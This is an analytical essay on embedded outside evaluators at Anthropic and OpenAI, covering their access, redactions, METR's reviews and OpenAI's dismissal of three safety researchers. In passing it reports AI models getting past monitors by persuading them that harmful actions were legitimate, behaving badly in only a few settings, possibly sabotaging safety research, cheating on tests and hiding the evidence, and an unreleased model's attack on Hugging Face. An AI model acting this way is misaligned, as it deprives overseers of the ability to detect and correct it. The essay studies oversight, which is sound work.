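Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged labs to slow down. Companies are unlikely to do so if they suspect that their competitors are cheating, so he wanted each frontier lab to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the lab's training process as well as its finished models. He called this "the key step for verifiability" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) and said Anthropic would do it whatever other companies did. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

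Both companies also made a commitment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that broke this pledge would presumably damage its reputation, but it could keep the pledge with little effort by inviting one evaluator to do one narrow study. Altman's promise was more demanding because outsiders can compare an evaluator's access with an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He was glad that OpenAI had let credible evaluators in at all, but thought it seemed to be retreating from the stronger of its two commitments.

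### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

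The exceptions include customer data, material protected by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture (internal structure) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would do a lot of damage, and the information is seldom relevant to risk. But METR's Frontier Risk Report relied on the best models having to write down long chains of reasoning, which depends partly on their architecture. Anthropic can share such details, but METR must first persuade it that they are relevant enough.

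METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards, and Anthropic can't veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as passages that reproduce confidential intellectual property, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs in a category. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it had. Without these comments, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction hid a training recipe or an embarrassing failure.

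The six evaluators work under an enforceable contract, and METR keeps their work separate from the rest of its staff, even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but it also means that few people at METR could notice if the team missed something.

Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees for a narrow study and must approve what the evaluator publishes. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval. METR's team is the only one in the top tier, and Anthropic's other partners have so far received less information and narrower rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report, with Anthropic holding a veto over what it published. SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages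 of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. This shows that an evaluator can learn a good deal without working in the company's offices, if the company is willing to answer questions.

The consultancy Accenture also evaluates Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic pays it for the work. Anthropic thinks governments or a fund with several contributors should eventually pay evaluators, but neither arrangement exists yet. Accenture can easily survive losing one client, so it depends less on Anthropic than a small firm would. Still, METR refuses payment, which gives readers one fewer reason to doubt its conclusions.

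### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, each with its own subject. Apollo will have the largest team of those whose size has been published. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control measures, or those of their successors.

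METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will be able to sample versions of the model saved at different points in training, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Goodfire, an AI company, will study what happens inside models during training.

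| Agreement | Subject | Main terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents, training and safeguards | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; special rule for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then probably monitoring | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
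| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness OpenAI has not yet fixed, but a long delay would make findings about fast-changing models much less useful. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a similar right.

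Goodfire's role is the least like an inspector's. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire may well help OpenAI train safer models, but a government that wants an independent opinion of OpenAI should ask one of the other three.

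### How far OpenAI's access falls short

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw chains of thought and many records of past tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. OpenAI also had to approve the staff Transluce sends.

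The most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. An unreleased model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public if it found in January that a similar model cheated on its tests and hid the evidence. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people above OpenAI's managers would know. Transluce has also promised to publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Other evaluators could easily copy this practice.

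Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thought conversations with employees mattered because "they help you find your blind spots". An evaluator who reads only the documents she requested may never learn of a problem that is widely known among staff.

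Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish a claim based only on an employee's word. If an engineer mentions over lunch that OpenAI switched off a monitor for two days in October, Apollo can report it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof, such as a log. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

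There is a decent case for requiring confirmation, since engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run and a public report shouldn't rest on a remark over lunch. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm the story, OpenAI learns that somebody told Apollo, and may be able to guess who. These rules give an employee with a serious complaint good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, which may have made others more careful.

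OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Her statement is probably true of the particular models and records each assessor needs. It doesn't address the complaint that Altman had promised general access, which would have let the evaluators choose what to look at.

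Apollo accepted less in November than it had called necessary in September, and described the result as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation. That seems reasonable, since it will learn more from four months of restricted access inside the lab than from waiting for better terms. The danger is that OpenAI and other labs will come to treat the pilot's terms as normal. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI on a broader assessment in early 2027, which will be an early sign of whether access is growing.

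### METR's October review of Anthropic's safeguards

Five days after Anthropic announced its new terms, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes had taken on the work under an older agreement. They didn't have employee-like access, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After the company read the draft, METR made small changes to the wording and improved the method of one experiment, but kept its conclusions.

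Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026. METR agreed, but mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, the conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

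Several of METR's objections concerned monitoring. Anthropic had tested how well models could act in secret and used the results to estimate whether they could get past its internal monitors. METR considered the test a poor proxy because it left out tricks such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tricks in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved models that behaved well in most settings and badly in a few, a kind of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely. METR thought this cast doubt on the argument as a whole.

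The private version of Anthropic's report contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors had responded. After reading them, METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. It also wanted someone to attack the monitoring system end to end, and wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

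In its reviews of earlier Anthropic reports, METR mostly found that the redactions made little difference to its view of the risk. This time, the missing examples made Anthropic's safeguards look better than they were, and even a careful reader of the public report could have trusted the monitors too much. METR could correct that impression in general terms, but readers still can't see how the monitors failed or how often.

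### METR's November assessment of research speed

On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI, a more sensitive subject. If each model does a larger share of the work of building the next one, dangerous abilities could appear faster than safeguards or laws can adapt.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

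Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

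The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested this figure was lower because the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An official who quotes "twice as fast" should also quote the range.

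METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI accounts for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. The rest would come from causes such as hiring, which one researcher called probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because engineers still have to wait for training runs.

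METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company announced that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but a legislator would probably react differently to "not yet two" and "about two, possibly more", and only someone with the private report could have pointed out the difference.

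On the same day METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". A company sets such a threshold so that it can prepare before a danger arrives, so a disagreement about whether a model has already crossed it is more urgent than one about a small numerical difference.

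### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods instead of more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had trouble even describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

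METR's published benchmark estimate of 1.9 is close to its overall estimate of 2. The withheld evidence may have agreed with the benchmarks, or some of it may have suggested a higher number and some a lower one. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it differently, which is unfortunate because the METR team was not unanimous.

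Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason. This is a strong reason to withhold a training method that makes research faster, and people who fear a race between labs should give it more weight than most people do. It is a weaker reason to withhold a forecast or a rough overall measure, from which a competitor could learn that Anthropic is moving fast but not how. Other companies and governments would also need those figures to verify that Anthropic had slowed down, as Amodei proposed.

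Anthropic also limited one of METR's questions midway through the work by dropping a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding. But a lab could use this figure to support a claim that it puts safety first, and METR had no power to require the check.

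METR had begun the assessment two months before Anthropic announced its new terms, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories set in October. So neither of METR's autumn reports fully tests those terms. The new terms might not have changed much in this case, because Anthropic decides what falls within a category and could probably have classed most of this evidence as commercially sensitive training information. METR's main defence would then be its right to dispute a redaction in public, but it noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

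People took the report seriously despite its redactions. NPR reported that it had raised concern about how close the leading labs were to AI that builds better AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation of the practice. They were relying largely on METR's reputation, so it matters a great deal whether METR is independent.

### The argument that METR is too close to Anthropic

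SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued on 16 September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, in which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

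Gyges is also concerned about money. METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR is also indirectly linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in the company. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The funder supported the organisation METR split off from, and METR more recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

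METR is also small. It had about 35 employees when Anthropic had thousands. Its staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they don't "play nice". Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a malicious lie.

That accusation goes too far, because Amodei openly described the proposal as something Anthropic was choosing to do. The social ties are better grounds for criticism. A METR researcher may find it hard to write that a friend's safety work is poor, and a declaration of financial interests would not reveal the friendship. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could afford this, and it would address the criticism better than another assurance from METR itself.

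METR does not appear to have replied to Gyges directly. The closest thing to a defence came nine days later in the personal essay by METR's Ajeya Cotra. She argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so other scientists can judge whether an investigation was any good. This, she said, would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators". She gave METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as an example, and thought a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as she could.

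Her defence works for the report on Hugging Face, but much less well for the November assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence she would want outsiders to inspect. She accepts that redactions will always limit this kind of openness. She also hopes that companies will learn safety techniques from one another through published evidence. That is easier for monitoring than for the speed of research, which Anthropic is trying to stop competitors from learning anything about.

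METR's conduct is probably better evidence than either essay. In October it told readers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked. In November it disagreed with the company about a warning threshold and put the redactions at the top of the page. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this. METR also disclosed that one member of its November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But readers can't tell from these reports what a less friendly evaluator would have found. Anthropic says it would like several evaluators to have METR's level of access and publish their own analyses. If two teams with different personal ties and funders read the same secret evidence and agreed, readers would have much more reason to trust them.

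### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic and Amodei both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners governments place inside the largest banks. A bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiner works there to notice trouble before it harms the public. Anthropic also uses the comparison to explain why it withholds its architecture, since both examiners and evaluators see the secrets of competing firms.

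Gyges objects that bank examiners work for the government and will send people to prison. The main point is right, although it is prosecutors who bring criminal cases. American law lets national bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Regulators can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers, and a bank that dislikes its examiner can't cancel the arrangement. By contrast, METR could not even keep a question about computing power on its agenda.

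METR does, however, have more freedom than bank examiners to publish what it finds. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential by law, including the rating a regulator gives a bank. The regulator doesn't need publicity because it can act on what it finds. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so publication is almost its only means of influence, and every redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a regulator. Because Anthropic has announced the arrangement so publicly, people would notice if the company ended it, but they would be less likely to notice if the company became slower to answer METR's questions.

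The banking rules also generally require a senior examiner of an American bank to wait a year after leaving the government before working for that bank. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cooling-off periods too. METR disclosed its team member's offer from Anthropic and had a colleague review the work. That is decent practice, but a fixed waiting period would remove the temptation more reliably.

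### Whether embedded evaluators may brief governments

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given embedded evaluators an explicit right to tell a government or an expert panel what they see. The evaluators can repeat anything in a published report. For anything else, METR's staff must still follow its confidentiality rules, even in a private meeting with a senator. Transluce can take its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its announcement includes no similar provision for taking them to a public authority.

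The House science committee held a briefing on 15 September with representatives of Anthropic, METR, Hugging Face and OpenAI about incidents in which developers lost control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the six evaluators' separation from their colleagues limits what officials can learn from such meetings. A METR researcher who is not one of the six may not know what they have seen at Anthropic, and one of the six generally can't tell a committee without the company's permission, unless the committee issues a subpoena.

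An official can still make good use of the arrangement by asking the lab for the evidence directly. METR's table of withheld evidence lists the kinds of figures Anthropic removed, so a regulator with the power to demand documents could use it to decide what to request. The EU's AI Office has that power for models on the European market, though its authority over unreleased models is disputed. An author on the International AI Safety Report has no such power and can only cite METR's conclusion with its range and note that most of the evidence is secret.

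According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, for example by helping to pay for them, securing their access and protecting their independence. The proposal could include a right for the evaluators to brief a named agency in confidence. This would reduce Anthropic's control over who hears bad news, but the company has already accepted that six outsiders should know nearly as much as its own risk team. An agency bound to secrecy would also be no more likely than the public to help Anthropic's competitors.

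## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two other members of its safety staff for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job as METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A written rule about who may talk to evaluators might have helped him. OpenAI agreed to such a rule with Apollo in November, about six weeks after the dismissals.

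### The leak inquiry

The events that led to the dismissals seem to have started with a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the technique improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source. Competitors would value such a technique, and OpenAI had another reason to worry about its secrets after one of its engineers was arrested, accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

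In September OpenAI's security team called in Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, reportedly with messages set to disappear. OpenAI suspected them of telling him about its model designs. Greenblatt had written METR's report on the Hugging Face attack with two other people, so OpenAI had already let him see confidential records, though presumably not its designs.

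The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, cites a Bloomberg source who said that the information went to a group that tests AI models and that some of it was about how OpenAI's systems are built. OpenAI did not name the staff or the group. The Journal soon named the three, relying on anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026).

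### The researchers' letter of 8 October

A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking the Astra story and said they didn't know who had. They argued that they had no motive, because the article undermined their own work on getting companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. This is plausible but doesn't settle much, since someone with the same worries might have hoped publicity would put pressure on OpenAI.

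They also wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their individual accounts differ considerably.

Korbak studied whether people can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought, and had helped find out why this had become harder with Astra-class models. He therefore probably knew some of the secrets OpenAI most wanted to protect while he was helping outsiders investigate something else. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI had given him its reason only verbally, without details of what he had said to METR or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026)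 also includes Korbak's account of meeting OpenAI's head of safety, after which he said a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, but in the letter the three mainly defended his dealings with other companies. He was trying to get AI developers to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required talking a lot to people outside OpenAI. The three wrote that he had coordinated with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any.

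Wang was a programme manager who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. She said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

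The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

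OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with METR, an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that some of the mishandling involved METR, although OpenAI did not link the dismissals to the group when it spoke to Fortune. OpenAI also released an internal memo from 7 October, the day before the three posted their letter. In the memo, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

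OpenAI's explanation is believable, though incomplete. An employee can sincerely worry about safety and still share secrets without permission, and a lab that tolerated this would have trouble keeping anything from its competitors. OpenAI also has decent reasons not to publish everything it found, including protecting the privacy of the people it dismissed and keeping the disputed facts secret.

### What neither side has documented

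But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the policies it calls clear, or said exactly what information left the company and when. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the three researchers leaked a valuable design or gave METR an answer that a manager later disliked.

The researchers don't appear to have published any written approvals, cleaned-up documents or messages. Some of the messages may no longer exist. Many people who work on sensitive subjects routinely use disappearing messages, but an employee who uses them with an outside investigator loses the best proof that he said nothing improper.

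METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. Its confidentiality rules would probably have prevented it from saying much. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because requests to an IT department and a warning to an executive normally leave records. If those records exist, OpenAI has them and could say whether they match her account without revealing anything about its models.

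OpenAI and the researchers also disagree about whether the rules were clear, and both could be partly right. OpenAI may have had a clear rule against discussing model designs with outsiders, but no settled procedure for a contact to follow when their investigator asked a question involving those designs.

### Criticism and questions from Congress

On 12 October, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed why voluntary oversight is dangerous. They wrote from experience of working inside a frontier lab and helping AI whistleblowers. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed the White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". The critics said OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly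 doing so. They accused the company of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour, and cited the agent incidents it had disclosed late.

They make a strong general point that a company under a voluntary scheme can share what it likes and hide the rest, whether or not it treated these three people fairly. Their charge of inconsistency is weaker, because a lab that opens some records to an evaluator hasn't agreed to let each employee decide what else to show. The reason Wang said she was given also had nothing to do with evaluators. People who help whistleblowers have probably seen employers invent reasons for a dismissal before. That experience informs their suspicion, but it may also make them quick to see a pretext.

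On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. Executives had replied that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time.

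The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. No answers appear to be public, and none of the three researchers appears to have sued by early December. OpenAI kept working with METR, which became one of its embedded assessors in November.

### Whether other staff became more reluctant to speak

The only direct evidence that the dismissals silenced other staff comes from the three researchers, who wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work as they had before. They were well placed to hear this from friends, but they have an interest in the dispute and gave no examples or numbers. Forlini describes continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, which shows that people were discussing the dismissals but not that they had stopped raising concerns. No current employee seems to have said publicly that the dismissals silenced them, though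 a frightened employee would be unlikely to say so.

Wang's warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next" is a reasonable prediction, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it themselves. OpenAI could test it by comparing how many concerns staff raised internally before and after October. Its embedded assessors could report how many employees declined to speak to them. A petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, which 394 OpenAI employees signed in July, also provides a rough public baseline. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, fear would be one possible explanation.

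### Little protection on the known facts

Employment in California is normally at will, so OpenAI could dismiss the three without proving misconduct or giving a written reason, as long as its real reason was legal. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, doesn't protect reports to METR or Redwood. Korbak says he was doing his job and doesn't claim to have blown the whistle to METR, so the lawmakers' word "whistleblower" doesn't fit him very well.

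A claim based on warnings inside OpenAI looks more promising. All three worked on safety, and at least some of them probably count as covered employees under SB 53. If one of them had given an executive a warning that met the law's conditions, such as one about a model nobody could monitor, and it probably contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Proof that the person had leaked model designs might well be enough. But no such warning appears to be public, and a court might treat Balesni's campaign for an industry commitment as policy advice. The letter of 8 October can't support a retaliation claim over the dismissals, because it came after them.

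The phone checks probably wouldn't give them a much better case. California limits employers' power to ask for personal messages, except for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

### Who decides what a contact may share

A staff contact shares information at the employer's request, within limits that may be vague, whereas whistleblower laws are designed for disclosures the employer doesn't want. The company should set those limits, since it owns the secrets and knows best what a competitor could do with them, but it should set them before the contact speaks. If it decides afterwards, the contact bears the risk of every borderline answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had borne a similar risk after sending a document to outside researchers.

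Suppose an evaluator investigating an attack by a lab's agents asks the contact why the agents' written reasoning is so hard to follow. An honest answer involves the model's design. If a written scope lets the contact share records of the agents' actions but requires approval for anything about architecture, he knows to ask first. Without a written scope, he must either obstruct the investigation or risk his job.

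No scope can cover every question, so the lab also needs **named contacts**, including someone who can rule on difficult requests within a day or so. That person should not be a manager whose own work is under investigation. The lab should also approve each person at the evaluator for particular subjects. Greenblatt was an authorised investigator of the Hugging Face attack but apparently an ordinary outsider on the design of Astra, so whether a message to him was allowed would depend on its subject.

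A log of what was shared could list the date, the people involved, the subject, any documents handed over and who approved anything outside the scope. It wouldn't need to record every sentence, since doing so would make conversations stilted and create more secrets to protect. If the lab and the evaluator each kept a copy, neither could easily change the record later. With such a log, OpenAI might have been able to show its board which disclosure broke the rules, or Korbak might have been able to show that his disclosures to METR followed them. Someone could still leave private messages out of the log, so contacts would also have to keep work conversations on channels that preserve them.

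The same idea applies to the other two cases. For Balesni's work with other companies, OpenAI could have kept the approved version of each document and the name of the person who approved it. An automatic expiry date on Wang's access to the executive's inbox would probably have prevented the incident she described.

Logs could also discourage the conversations that evaluators most need. An employee who thinks her managers are hiding a danger won't tell an evaluator if those managers will read about it in the log. She needs a separate, confidential way to raise a complaint, with its own written limits so that nobody can use it to pass on designs unrelated to the danger.

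Contacts will still make mistakes, so a lab could promise not to dismiss a contact for an honest mistake that he reports promptly. A contact who expects to lose his job over a mistake is more likely to hide it, and then the lab won't know to ask the evaluator to delete information it shouldn't have received.
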